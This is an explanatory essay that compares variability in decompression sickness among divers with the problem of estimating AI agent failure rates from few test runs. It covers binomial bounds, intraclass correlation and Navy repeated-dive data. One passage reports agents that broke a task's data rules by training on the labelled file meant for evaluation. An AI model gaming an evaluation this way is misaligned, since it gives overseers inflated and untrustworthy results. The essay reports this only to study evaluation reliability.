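# Decompression sickness, individual variability and the estimation of AI failure rates from few trials

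## What is decompression sickness, and what has it to do with testing AI?

Decompression sickness (DCS), which divers call the bends, is an illness that arises when gas bubbles form in the body as the surrounding pressure falls. Most cases follow dives on compressed gas, but *Decompression Sickness* (Moon and Mitchell, 2025) also lists spacewalks, work in pressurised caissons, and airline flights soon after a dive. The illness is uncommon on ordinary dives, and when several divers make the same dive, one may fall ill while the others notice nothing.

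An AI system can show a seemingly similar pattern, handling a task safely many times and then doing damage on the next attempt. Testers usually have few attempts from which to judge how likely that is. One could argue by analogy that because divers respond differently to the same exposure, testers should assume that an AI system's failure rate differs from one setting of use to another. Whether the diving evidence supports that conclusion depends on why divers respond differently.

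### Gas, bubbles and symptoms

A diver breathes gas at the pressure of the surrounding water. At 30 metres that pressure is four times the pressure at the surface. The pressure of the nitrogen in the diver's air therefore rises from 0.79 to about 3.2 atmospheres (Mitchell, 2024, *Decompression illness*). Blood picks up the extra nitrogen in the lungs and carries it to the tissues, where it dissolves. The brain fills quickly because it has a rich blood supply, while fat fills slowly because it gets less blood and can hold a great deal of nitrogen. A deeper dive drives more gas into the tissues, and a longer one gives the slow tissues more time to take it up.

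On the way up, the nitrogen flows back out through the lungs, but this takes time. If the outside pressure falls faster than a tissue can shed its gas, the dissolved gas is left at a higher pressure than its surroundings. Physiologists call this state supersaturation, and bubbles cannot form without it. How they form is not fully settled. A bubble that started from nothing in blood would need a supersaturation of more than 11 megapascals, yet researchers have detected bubbles in people whose supersaturation was at most about 0.03 megapascals. The usual explanation is that tiny pockets of gas already in the body act as seeds, though the evidence for them is circumstantial. Doolette (2000) notes in *Uncertainties in Predicting Decompression Illness* that predicting how many bubbles an ascent will produce would require knowing the number of seeds, and data on that are scarce.

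Bubbles can damage tissue directly, block small vessels, and set off inflammation and clotting. Bubbles in the veins travel to the lungs, which normally filter them out. About a quarter of adults have a patent foramen ovale (PFO), a small opening in the heart through which bubbles can bypass the lungs. It poses little risk to most of these people; the large openings associated with DCS occur in fewer than 2% of the population.

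By Mitchell's figures, 50 to 65% of cases involve pain, often a deep ache around a shoulder, elbow, hip or knee, and 40 to 50% involve patchy tingling. Spinal cord injury causes weakness in 20 to 25%, and 10 to 20% involve vertigo or other balance symptoms. The worst cases end in paralysis or death. Symptoms tend to come on fast. In a series of more than 5,000 cases, 98% of the severe ones began within an hour. Doctors treat serious cases by putting the diver back under pressure in a chamber and giving them oxygen.

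### What the dive predicts and what it does not

A dive profile describes a diver's exposure by recording depth, time and breathing gas over the dive. Researchers count dives in man-dives. One man-dive is one dive by one person, so ten divers who each make the same dive twice contribute twenty. *Within-diver variability in venous gas emboli (VGE) following repeated dives* (Doolette and Murphy, 2023) shows how closely a laboratory can hold a profile fixed. Its data come from the US Navy Experimental Diving Unit in Florida, which simulates dives in a pressurised chamber. Staff there kept the pressure to within about half a foot of seawater and the timing to within a few seconds, and also controlled temperature and the divers' workload.

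Two of the profiles went to 170 feet (52 metres) for 30 minutes and had the same total time in decompression stops, the pauses a diver makes on the way up to let gas escape. They differed only in how they divided that time among depths. The traditional schedule produced 3 cases of DCS in 192 man-dives (1.6%). The other schedule, which spent more of the stop time deeper, produced 10 in 198 (5.1%).

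A dive's profile predicts the average risk of DCS well, but not which diver will be hurt on which day. Evidence that exposure predicts average risk goes back to J. S. Haldane, the British physiologist behind the first decompression tables. When Doolette replotted Haldane's experiments on goats, the share of animals with symptoms rose with pressure along an S-shaped curve. Conditions during the dive also affect the average risk. In human trials that Mitchell reviews, divers who were warm at depth and cold on the way up had at least ten times the risk of divers who were cold first and warm later.

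The worse of the two Navy schedules illustrates the second statement, since 188 of its 198 man-dives ended without DCS. Divers who follow the rules can still get DCS. Mitchell cites a series of 52 mostly mild cases after dives planned with tables, in which 20 of the divers had stayed within their table's limits. For recreational diving as a whole, prospective studies put confirmed DCS at about one case in 10,000 dives.

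Because cases of DCS are so few, researchers often measure venous gas emboli (VGE) instead. These are bubbles in the veins, which are more common than DCS and which an ultrasound operator can see passing through the heart and grade by number. Currens, Doolette and Murphy (2025), in *Venous gas emboli (VGE) in 2-D echocardiographic images following movement*, pooled 1,196 man-dives with 41 cases of DCS. They used each diver's highest grade, including readings taken after the diver flexed an arm or leg to shake bubbles loose. DCS followed none of the 177 man-dives at grade 0 and 18 of the 317 (5.7%) at grade 4, the highest grade. Bubble grades therefore track risk across many dives, but they are a poor predictor of whether one diver will get DCS, since about 94% of man-dives at grade 4 did not lead to it.

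### Testing an AI system

In an AI evaluation, people set an AI system tasks under known conditions and score what it does. The expensive evaluations test agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that measure advanced AI, treats agent evaluations as a separate category because the agent's reliability and the software around the model raise extra questions of method.

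A deployment instance is one setting in which someone uses an AI system, defined by the task, prompt, context, tools and user. A run is one execution of the system in one instance, and corresponds to a man-dive. The failure rate is the probability that a run or man-dive ends in the harm being counted. It is less clear whether an instance resembles a diver or a dive profile, and that question needs a separate argument.

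AI agents can give different results when run repeatedly with the same settings. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two models 52 times, with the same data, prompt and computing budget. The quality of the result varied more between runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. In 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%), the agent delivered code that broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation. This rate happens to be close to the 3.4% of man-dives that ended in DCS in the Navy's bubble data.

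Few testers repeat a task 52 times, mainly because of the cost. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compiled prices from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the median price was $3.26 per task and the most expensive configuration cost $32. Sixty runs of one task would therefore cost about $200 at the median price and $1,900 at the highest. Sixty runs of each of the 50 tasks the leaderboard uses would cost about $10,000 at the median price and $96,000 at the highest, for one agent on one benchmark.

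Testers therefore tend to spend their money on more tasks rather than more runs of each. The ten public agent benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) contain 45 to 607 tasks each, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers score an agent from a single run per task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes recent benchmarks for robots and other physical systems that use one to three attempts. Terminal-Bench uses more than usual, with five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. Testers can usually hope for tens of runs per task at most.

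A handful of runs may be enough to detect ordinary failures, because agents fail often on these benchmarks (the median failure rate ranges from 27% to 77%, depending on the benchmark). Serious harm should be much rarer, so a small test may well record none.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a tester makes n runs, that each has the same probability p of failing, and that no run affects another. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is

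P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Diving researchers use the same idea. In *The probability and severity of decompression sickness*, Howle, Weber and colleagues describe a line of models that treat each dive as ending in DCS or not, and calculate the probability of DCS from the exposure.

With no failures, k is 0 and the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with such a clean result. For 95% confidence, one looks for the rate at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

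(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 clean runs the exact bound is 4.9%.

| Trials, none failing | 95% upper bound | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 177 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 4.9% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After sixty runs without a failure, the true rate could still be zero, one in a million, or as high as about one in twenty. The row for 177 trials uses the Navy's count of man-dives at bubble grade 0. Currens and colleagues write that a zero grade had a "100% negative predictive value" in their data. That is true of those dives, but they are also compatible with a risk of up to 1.7%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000, the rate in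 recreational diving, would take nearly 30,000 dives without a case.

The calculation assumes a common failure rate and independent runs. The formula gives 4.9% whether a tester makes sixty runs in one deployment instance or one run in each of sixty instances. But if some instances are much more dangerous than others, the two tests are not equivalent, because the first samples only one instance.

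### The question, and three explanations

Does the fact that divers on the same profile have unequal outcomes give a tester who must estimate risk from few runs reason to treat AI failure rates as heterogeneous across deployment instances? Failure rates are heterogeneous if they differ between units and the differences persist when the units are tested again. A unit is anything that can be tested repeatedly, here a diver or a deployment instance. The tester needs to estimate the risk over the instances a system will meet in use, which may not resemble those in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions.

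Unequal outcomes can have three quite different explanations.

Some units may be consistently riskier than others. A diver with a large PFO has it on every dive. Similarly, one instance of an AI system may have misleading instructions that make it fail repeatedly.

Or each unit's own risk may change over time. Something about the diver that day, perhaps unmeasured, may make bubbles more likely or the body less tolerant of them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the company hosting an AI model can change the software behind it at any time, so the "same" system may differ slightly from one day to the next.

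Chance alone could also explain why some divers get DCS and others don't. If every diver has a 5% risk on every dive, a few will get DCS even though they are no more susceptible than the rest. Chance can also produce different outcomes for the same diver. A diver whose risk stayed at 5% would have a 40% chance of getting DCS at least once in ten dives, and almost no chance of getting it on all ten. In Divers Alert Network's *Researcher Profile*, a 2016 interview, Doolette says that Navy divers who repeat an identical dive get DCS on some occasions and not on others, and calls this "clear evidence" that a person's susceptibility changes from day to day. Susceptibility may well change, but a constant risk could produce the same pattern. Bubble grades carry more information than whether a diver got DCS, and Doolette and Murphy attribute about a third of the variation in those grades to differences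 between divers.

An invented example shows how alike the three can look. Suppose three populations of divers each have an average risk of 5% per dive. In the first, a tenth of divers have a 50% risk on every dive and the rest have none. In the second, all divers are alike, but each has a bad day one time in ten, at random, when the risk is 50%, and no risk on other days. In the third, everyone's risk is 5% on every dive. If sixty divers drawn at random from any of these populations dive once each, there will be three cases on average and a 4.6% chance of no cases. If the same sixty make ten dives each, there will be about thirty cases. In the first population, these will occur in about six people, and in the other two, in about 24. Counting cases will never distinguish the second population from the third, however many dives are counted.

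## How can differences between individuals be told apart from chance?

Researchers have to test the same people more than once to distinguish stable individual differences from chance. One yes-or-no result from each person is not enough, however many people take part.

### One result from each person

Imagine that 200 people, picked at random from a large population, make the same dive once and 10 of them get DCS. Everyone in the population may have a 5% risk, or 5% of people may get DCS every time they make this dive while the other 95% never do. Under either explanation, the expected number of cases is 10, and the chance of seeing exactly 10 is about 13%.

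The same holds for any mixture of risks. Suppose unit i has its own failure rate p_i, and these rates have some distribution with mean p. A unit picked at random then fails with probability

P(failure) = E[p_i] = p

where E stands for the average over the population. If half the divers have a 2% risk and half have 8%, a random diver has a 5% risk. Only the mean of the distribution enters the formula. The number of failures among n such units follows the same binomial distribution whatever the spread of the rates, so testing more people once each gives a better estimate of p and no information about the spread.

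The only way around this problem is to measure something else about the divers. If most of the 10 cases were in divers with a large PFO, that would be evidence that risk differs between people with and without one. But this method can detect only differences in risk that are related to the measured trait.

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines 1,000 patients who each try a drug for erectile dysfunction once, with success in 700. This could equally mean that the drug works for 70% of patients or that it works for every patient 70% of the time. Many readers would conclude the first, and Senn complains that drug companies almost never run the kind of trial that could tell the two apart. A more recent paper on Alzheimer's treatments, *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, makes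 the same complaint about labelling patients as responders and non-responders.

Sorting units by their results can make chance look like a stable difference. Senn describes a re-analysis of a heart drug trial in which the drug appeared to raise mortality at 10 of the 31 centres. Other researchers had taken this as a sign that the drug harmed some kinds of patient. But the centres were so small that chance alone would have produced about 10 such reversals, and the re-analysis found no more variation between centres than chance would produce.

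### Testing the same people again

The first dive can't show whether everyone has a 5% risk of DCS or whether the 10 people who got it always do, but having those 10 repeat the dive can. If everyone's risk is 5%, the expected number of cases among them is 0.5, and there is a 60% chance of none. If they always get DCS, there will be 10 cases.

Researchers could also repeat the dive with all 200 people and count those who get DCS on exactly one of the two dives. The expected count is 19 if everyone has the same risk, but the count will be zero if each person either always or never gets DCS.

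Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give a similar example with possibly biased coins. If someone flips every coin twice and about a quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter tails both times and half one of each, then almost all the coins must be close to fair. Differing biases would have produced more matching pairs. This works although two flips give very little information about any one coin.

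Learning about a particular individual takes far more repeats. On a diving forum, Doolette imagined ten divers each making an identical dive 100 times, to find out whether some diver "F" gets DCS more often than the rest and some diver "J" never does. As far as Doolette knew, nobody had done this. If every diver had the same 5% risk on every dive, most would get through ten dives without DCS and look like diver J, but fewer than 1% would get through 100.

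### Splitting the variance

Real populations probably lie somewhere between equal risks and all-or-nothing risks, so one needs a measure of how far they lie from each. Score each result as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A single result from a randomly chosen unit has variance p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

The between-unit variance, Var(p_i), measures how much failure rates differ between units. The within-unit variance, E[p_i(1 − p_i)], measures how unpredictable a unit's results are, on average, when its rate is known. The between-unit variance equals E[p_i²] − p² and the within-unit variance equals p − E[p_i²], so they add up to p − p². Since this total depends only on the average rate p, for a given p one part can increase only if the other decreases by the same amount. With an average DCS risk of 5%, the total is 0.0475. It is all within-unit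 variance if everyone has the same risk, and all between-unit variance if 5% of people always get DCS and the rest never do.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-unit share:

ICC = Var(p_i) / [p(1 − p)]

It is 0 for equal risks and 1 for all-or-nothing risks. As Chatfield and Farewell (2021) explain in *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence*, it is also the correlation between two results from the same unit. That gives it a practical meaning, because the chance that a unit which has failed once will fail again is

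P(failure after an earlier failure) = p + ICC × (1 − p)

Geneticists use an equivalent formula for identical twins, who are in effect two trials of one set of genes. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* gives the genetic share of variance on the yes-or-no scale as (λ − 1)K/(1 − K), where K is the proportion of the population with the disease and λ is how many times as common the disease is in the identical twins of patients.

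Risk can differ greatly between individuals even when the ICC is small. Suppose half of all divers have no risk and the other half have a 10% risk. The ICC is only 0.053, yet a diver who has had DCS once has twice the average risk of getting it next time. Chatfield and Farewell were surprised by how much variation an ICC of 0.04 allows. With that ICC and an average rate of 10%, the middle 95% of units have rates from 2% to 25% if the rates follow a beta distribution (described below).

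With two dives per person, one can estimate the ICC by counting mixed results:

ICC ≈ 1 − (people with mixed results) / (number expected if all risks were equal)

This is a special case of the Fleiss–Cuzick estimator, one of several that John, Bang and colleagues (2026) compare in *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials*. (An N-of-1 trial repeatedly compares two treatments in a single patient.) The estimate is about 0 if 19 of the 200 divers have mixed results, and 1 if none do.

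The same calculation applies to AI systems, with tasks as the units and runs as the repeats. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem for each of two prompts. They estimate the within-problem variance by averaging

[R/(R − 1)] × f_i(1 − f_i)

over the problems, where R is the number of runs per problem and f_i is the share of runs that failed on problem i. (They count passes, but the formula is the same for failures.) To get the between-problem variance, they take the variance of the observed shares and subtract the part that comes from having only R runs. With one run per problem the formula divides by zero, and neither component can be estimated.

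### The beta-binomial model

The ICC summarises the spread of failure rates in one number. To predict how many units will fail once, twice or never, one needs the shape of the distribution as well. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. In the beta-binomial model, each unit draws its own rate p_i from this distribution and keeps it for all m of its trials. The probability of exactly k failures is

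P(k) = [m! / (k! (m − k)!)] × B(k + α, m − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The parameters fix the mean and the ICC:

p = α / (α + β) and ICC = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The table applies the model to 200 people with an average risk of 5%. The last four columns give the expected number of people who get DCS never, once, twice, or at least three times in ten dives. The top and bottom rows are the two limiting cases.

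| ICC | Cases on the first dive | New cases when those people dive again | Never | Once | Twice | Three or more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 120 | 63 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.053 | 10 | 1.0 | 132 | 46 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.4 | 152 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 190 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

As the ICC rises, the same 100 or so cases fall on fewer people. The extra spread also shows up in the variance of the number of failures per unit, which is

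m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) Var(p_i)

The first term is the ordinary binomial variance. The second is the excess due to differing rates, which is zero when m is 1. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) applies this formula to the number of girls in more than 35,000 families in Saxony with eight children each. The observed variance was 2.16, compared with 2.00 for a pure binomial. Dividing the excess by m(m − 1), which is 56, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the families' underlying chance of having a girl.

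An excess this small takes many units to detect. With about 750 families, it would only just have reached statistical significance, even though having a girl is close to a fifty-fifty event. An excess is even harder to detect when the event is a rare harm. The first two rows of the table differ by half a case when the 10 affected people dive again, which is too little for an experiment of that size to distinguish them reliably. According to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to trials that assign whole groups of patients to treatments, ICC estimates are often very imprecise when there are few groups. Most units also have no failures when a harm is rare, which can cause problems for the estimators. One estimator that John and colleagues tried breaks down for any patient with no successes or no failures, so they added a tiny constant to such counts.

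Even a precise ICC does not determine the shape of the distribution. Tian and colleagues show that m results per unit carry information only about the first m moments of the rates, meaning the averages of p_i, p_i² and so on up to the m-th power. Two results per unit therefore give only the mean and the variance. In the earlier example, half the divers have a 10% risk and the rest have none. A population in which a fifth of divers have a 15% risk and the rest have 2.5% has the same mean and variance, so two dives per person could never separate the two populations. With three dives each, the expected number of people who get DCS every time is 5 in 10,000 in the first population and about 7 in the second. The beta-binomial model gives definite answers about the most vulnerable units partly because it assumes a shape that may be impossible to check from the data.

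### Why the ICC depends on the scale

Doolette and Murphy report an ICC of 0.33 for bubble grades. Using that number in the formulas above as if it described DCS would be a mistake, because it describes bubbles and is on a different scale.

Their statistical model, an ordinal logistic model, assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind each grade. Statisticians call such a quantity latent, because nobody observes it directly. A higher grade appears whenever the latent quantity crosses a threshold. Each diver has a constant personal offset, which varies between divers with variance s², and each dive adds a random amount whose variance the model fixes at π²/3, or about 3.29. The latent ICC is

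s² / (s² + π²/3)

and a value of 0.33 corresponds to an s² of about 1.6.

For a yes-or-no outcome there is a single threshold, and s is the spread of the units' log odds, the logarithm of p_i/(1 − p_i). When s is small, a shift of s in the log odds changes the failure rate by about s × p(1 − p). The between-unit variance is then about s² × [p(1 − p)]², and dividing by the total variance gives

ICC ≈ s² × p(1 − p)

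For a rare harm, p(1 − p) is close to p, so the ICC shrinks roughly in proportion to the risk. Most units are so far below the threshold that even sizeable differences between them change the failure rate only slightly in absolute terms. The latent ICC does not change with the risk, because its formula does not include p.

In published examples, the same latent ICC corresponded to a smaller yes-or-no ICC when the outcome was rarer. In a simulation by Chatfield and Farewell, a latent ICC of 0.046 corresponded to a yes-or-no ICC of 0.037 when the average rate was 50% and 0.015 when it was 10%. Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002), in *Partitioning variation in multilevel models*, analysed whether 800 people in Britain favoured the Conservatives in 1983. The latent ICC was 0.041 and the yes-or-no ICC was 0.034. For people whose left-wing views made their chance of favouring the party only 7.6%,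 the yes-or-no ICC was about 0.011.

Suppose, for illustration, that the latent ICC for DCS were also 0.33 and that the divers' offsets followed a normal distribution, as in Doolette and Murphy's model. The yes-or-no ICC would be about 0.10 at an average risk of 5% and about 0.0004 at an average risk of one case in 10,000 dives. These values also depend on the assumed distribution. Chatfield and Farewell assume one with fewer units at very high risk. For rare outcomes, a latent ICC of 0.33 then corresponds to a yes-or-no ICC about equal to the average risk, which would be about 0.0001 at one case in 10,000 dives.

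The two scales suit different questions. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, warn against using a latent ICC directly to calculate a trial's sample size, which depends on the correlation between observed outcomes. But people's risks can differ substantially even when the yes-or-no ICC is tiny. In the illustration with one case in 10,000 dives, a diver who had already had DCS once would have about five times the average risk.

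Cancer risk can differ greatly between people even when genes explain little of the variation in susceptibility. In *Inequality in genetic cancer risk suggests bad genes rather than bad luck*, Stensrud and Valberg (2017) used Nordic twin data in which genes accounted for 9% of the latent variation in susceptibility to head and neck cancer. They calculate that the fifth of people with the highest genetic risk would have 12 times as many cases as the fifth with the lowest.

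### Changing risk and chance

Repeated results can show how much of the variance lies within units, but not what causes it. Suppose a diver's risk on a given day is q, which varies from day to day around that diver's average p_i. The within-unit variance then has two parts of its own:

E[p_i(1 − p_i)] = E[Var(q)] + E[q(1 − q)]

where Var(q) is the variance of one diver's risk over days. The first part comes from changes in risk, and the second is the chance that remains once the day's risk is known. For the earlier population of divers with one bad day in ten, the within-unit variance is 0.0475, of which 0.0225 comes from the bad days. With a constant 5% risk the total is the same, but none of it comes from bad days. At the other extreme, some hidden condition might arise on one day in twenty and always cause DCS. Chance would then play no part once the condition was known, and the record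 of cases would look just the same.

The reason is the same as for the single dive by 200 people. Each diver has a separate risk on each day, and researchers see only one result for it. More days give more combinations of diver and day, but still only one result for each.

Some changes in risk show up in the pattern of cases. A diver whose periods of higher risk last for weeks will have cases that cluster in time, and a cause that affects everyone in the chamber at once will make cases cluster by day. But yes-or-no results cannot reveal a cause that affects one diver at a time and varies independently from dive to dive.

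Detecting such causes requires several results from the same unit under the same conditions. Martin and colleagues had such results for blood sugar control in patients with diabetes at 430 British general practices, each of which contributed many patients every year. The correlation between two patients of the same practice was 0.035 for measurements from the same year and 0.019 for measurements from different years, so part of the similarity between them was specific to the year. A diver can't provide repeated results under the same conditions, because a second dive on the same day would start with nitrogen left over from the first.

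The other approach is to measure the suspected causes. Divers Alert Network's *NEW Bubble Study* plans to have participants dive one profile each week for six weeks and to look for factors that explain why their bubbles vary. Doolette and Murphy infer that the variation within their divers must come from some uncontrolled, and perhaps uncontrollable, bodily or pre-dive factor. That is plausible, but the bubble grades alone do not identify such a factor or show how much variation would remain if it were controlled.

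AI testers can run a system many times in quick succession, which helps, but the runs may still differ in ways nobody recorded. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes within-task variance as the agent's inconsistency, but lists tool errors, rate limits and unstable responses from outside services among its sources, along with the model's random choice of words. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of a problem in one batch and did not know the order in which the provider processed them. They therefore could not have detected a gradual change in the service, and any such change would count as within-problem variance.

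## Do some divers carry a higher risk, or does each diver's risk change from day to day?

Early decompression tables divided dives into safe and unsafe ones. Haldane later wrote that decompression sickness "has now practically disappeared" except where people had not followed the rules.

Haldane's goat experiments had already shown that no such line exists. The experimenters kept groups of 4 to 23 goats under pressure, usually for four hours, then brought most of them back to normal pressure within ten minutes. The share of goats that got sick rose gradually along an S-shaped curve, rather than jumping from none to all. Doolette points out that a curve of this kind never reaches zero, so the limit in a decompression table marks a level of risk that the table's makers accept. Models that estimate the probability of DCS for each dive profile now underlie most US Navy decompression procedures,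 according to workshop slides from the National Academies.

The curve records how many goats had symptoms but not which ones, so it can't show whether some goats had lower limits than others or whether every goat's limit varied from day to day.

Doolette's paper also estimates how much sensitivity to DCS varies, using data on three steps that lead to it. For each step it gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This was 0.14 for gas uptake in the brains of nine sheep, 0.39 for the number of bubbles formed in water flowing through a nozzle, and 0.26 for an immune reaction to bubbles in human blood. If the steps multiply together, their squared coefficients roughly add:

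0.14² + 0.39² + 0.26² ≈ 0.49²

However, these data mix different kinds of variation. The sheep differed from each other, the nozzle experiment involved no individuals at all, and the blood data came from six people who gave six samples each. We therefore can't use the total of 0.49 to work out how much of a diver's sensitivity would remain a week later.

Doolette became interested in the problem when a friend who had made thousands of dives got DCS after a wreck dive in 1985. In the Divers Alert Network interview, Doolette remembers thinking, "Why him, and why that day?" The first question is about how risk differs between divers, and the second is about how one diver's risk changes from day to day.

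### The same divers on the same dives

Doolette and Murphy could address both parts of this question because the Navy had often tested the same divers on the same dive several times. They combined four trials, in which 244 divers made 838 man-dives on six profiles.

| Profile | Man-dives | Cases of DCS | Repeated dives with bubble grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, 52 m for 30 minutes, traditional stops | 192 | 3 (1.6%) | 159 |
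| Air, 52 m for 30 minutes, deeper stops | 198 | 10 (5.1%) | 172 |
| Nitrogen-oxygen, 34 m for 155 minutes, 30-minute oxygen periods | 96 | 2 (2.1%) | 69 |
| Nitrogen-oxygen, 34 m for 155 minutes, shorter oxygen periods | 136 | 8 (5.9%) | 119 |
| Air, 40 m for 20 minutes | 96 | 0 | 71 |
| Helium-oxygen rebreather, 49 to 61 m for 82 to 150 minutes | 120 | 1 (0.8%) | 103 |

Bubble grades were available for 834 of these man-dives. Of those, 693 came from 151 divers who did the same profile two to nine times, typically at least a week apart. The divers avoided other pressure changes for two or three days before and after each dive, so leftover nitrogen should not have affected the next result. The same technician generally used the same ultrasound equipment throughout a profile.

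Most divers had a wide range of grades on the same profile. The ICC was 0.33, so 67% of the variation in grades was within individual divers. The ICC was 0.37 for readings taken at rest. The rebreather "profile" combined six schedules designed to carry equal risk, which might have made divers look more changeable than they were, but the ICC was slightly lower without those dives, at 0.30. Doolette and Murphy give no confidence intervals for these figures.

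An ICC of 0.33 still leaves room for large differences between divers. In the statistical model behind it, a diver one standard deviation above the average has about 3.6 times the average diver's odds of exceeding any given bubble grade. Compared with a diver one standard deviation below the average, the odds are about 13 times as high. One dive is a poor guide to a diver's usual level, but several dives are a better one. The share of variation in the average of k dives that reflects stable differences is

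k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

With an ICC of 0.33, this is about 66% for four dives and 82% for nine. (The formula applies to the latent quantity behind the grades, so it is only a rough guide to the grades themselves.)

The result might also differ in other groups of divers. Navy divers must meet medical and fitness standards, which probably makes them more alike than divers in general. If the between-diver variance were twice as large among recreational divers and the within-diver variance were the same, the ICC would be 0.50. Doolette and Murphy do not break their results down by age, sex or PFO.

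In a subset of Navy divers, most with three or more dives on a profile, 21 divers (22%) had the same bubble grade every time. Most of these 21 were always at grade 4, the top of the scale. Some of that consistency may come from the scale, since a diver with many bubbles and a diver with even more both get grade 4.

### Similar results at altitude

Bubbling also varies within people in experiments at simulated altitude. Ånell, Grönkvist and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-Individual Test-Retest Variation Regarding Venous Gas Bubble Formation During High Altitude Exposures*, took 19 men to the equivalent of 24,000 feet (7,315 metres) at least twice. They also calculated an ICC from an experiment published by other researchers in 1986, in which 28 people went to about 16,500 feet on three days in a row.

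| Exposure | People | ICC | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 feet, 70 minutes, 54% oxygen | 7 | 0.32 | −0.51 to 0.86 |
| 24,000 feet, 20 to 30 minutes, 54% oxygen | 13 | 0.34 | −0.24 to 0.75 |
| 24,000 feet, 20 to 30 minutes, 90% oxygen | 13 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.51 |
| 16,500 feet, 6 hours | 28 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.71 |

The first two estimates are close to the Navy's, but the groups were so small that the intervals allow anything from no stable differences to very large ones. The older experiment gives better evidence that stable differences exist, partly because eight of its 28 subjects never produced any bubbles. But its three exposures were on consecutive days, so a temporary condition that lasted all three days would have looked like a permanent trait.

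Individual men's bubble scores still varied a good deal in the 2022 study. Eight of the 19 had a low score on one occasion and a high one on another. Differences in gas uptake are unlikely to explain this, because everyone starts an ascent from sea level with tissues already saturated with nitrogen. Ånell and colleagues think that bubbles formed more easily on some days. One man who went from low to high had sore muscles after hard training the day before, and another reported flu-like symptoms the day after an exposure. The researchers had not asked everyone about soreness or illness, so these two cases only suggest possible causes.

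### From bubbles to illness

If a diver gets DCS on the days when they bubble most, that is evidence that their risk really changes, because a constant risk combined with chance would not produce this link. Doolette and Murphy looked for the link in the repeated dives. Only 12 cases of DCS occurred, mostly in divers whose bubble grades varied, and they came with the diver's highest or second-highest grade. Simon Mitchell, the editor of Diving and Hyperbaric Medicine, introduced the study in the journal in 2023, calling it a "landmark paper" and noting that DCS had almost always come with high bubble grades.

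The link is weaker than it sounds. At least five of the 12 cases were in divers who had done the profile only twice, so their grade had to be either their highest or their second highest. For readings taken at rest, three of the 12 cases occurred with the diver's lowest grade. Doolette and Murphy advise caution because there were so few cases. The idea is still plausible because DCS is more common at higher grades when all divers are pooled, but these 12 cases add only a little support.

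Among the study's dives with bubble grades, DCS occurred in 7.1% of those by people who did a profile only once, compared with 1.7% of repeated dives. Of the 24 cases of DCS, 22 had bubble grades. Twelve of those were in repeated dives, so the other 10 must have been among the 141 graded single dives. The mix of profiles doesn't explain the gap, because at each profile's overall rate the single dives would have produced only three or four cases. One likely reason is that divers who got DCS often did not come back to repeat the dive. If so, the data provide little information about how often DCS recurs in the same person, which is the most direct evidence of a stable difference in risk.

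One diver did have symptoms twice, with an itchy, mottled rash and grade 4 bubbles after each of two identical dives. The rash was unusual, since 11 of the 12 cases were pain in the knees or shoulders. Its recurrence could be a sign of lasting susceptibility, but one diver is too few to rule out coincidence.

Even a precise ICC for bubbles would not give the ICC for DCS, because people may also differ in how their bodies respond to bubbles. *Enriched Air Nitrox Breathing Reduces Venous Gas Bubbles after Simulated SCUBA Diving* (Souday, Koning and colleagues, 2016) reports 14 minor decompression incidents, all itching, in 71 chamber dives. The dives with itching did not have higher bubble scores than the rest, and two of the 14 had no detectable bubbles. Itching is a mild outcome and may not have the same cause as more serious DCS. But if some people consistently tolerate bubbles better than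 others, bubble grades will not show that difference.

### Traits that stay with a diver

A PFO is the best-studied example of such a trait. It can raise the risk without making a diver produce more bubbles, because it lets bubbles bypass the lungs (a right-to-left shunt).

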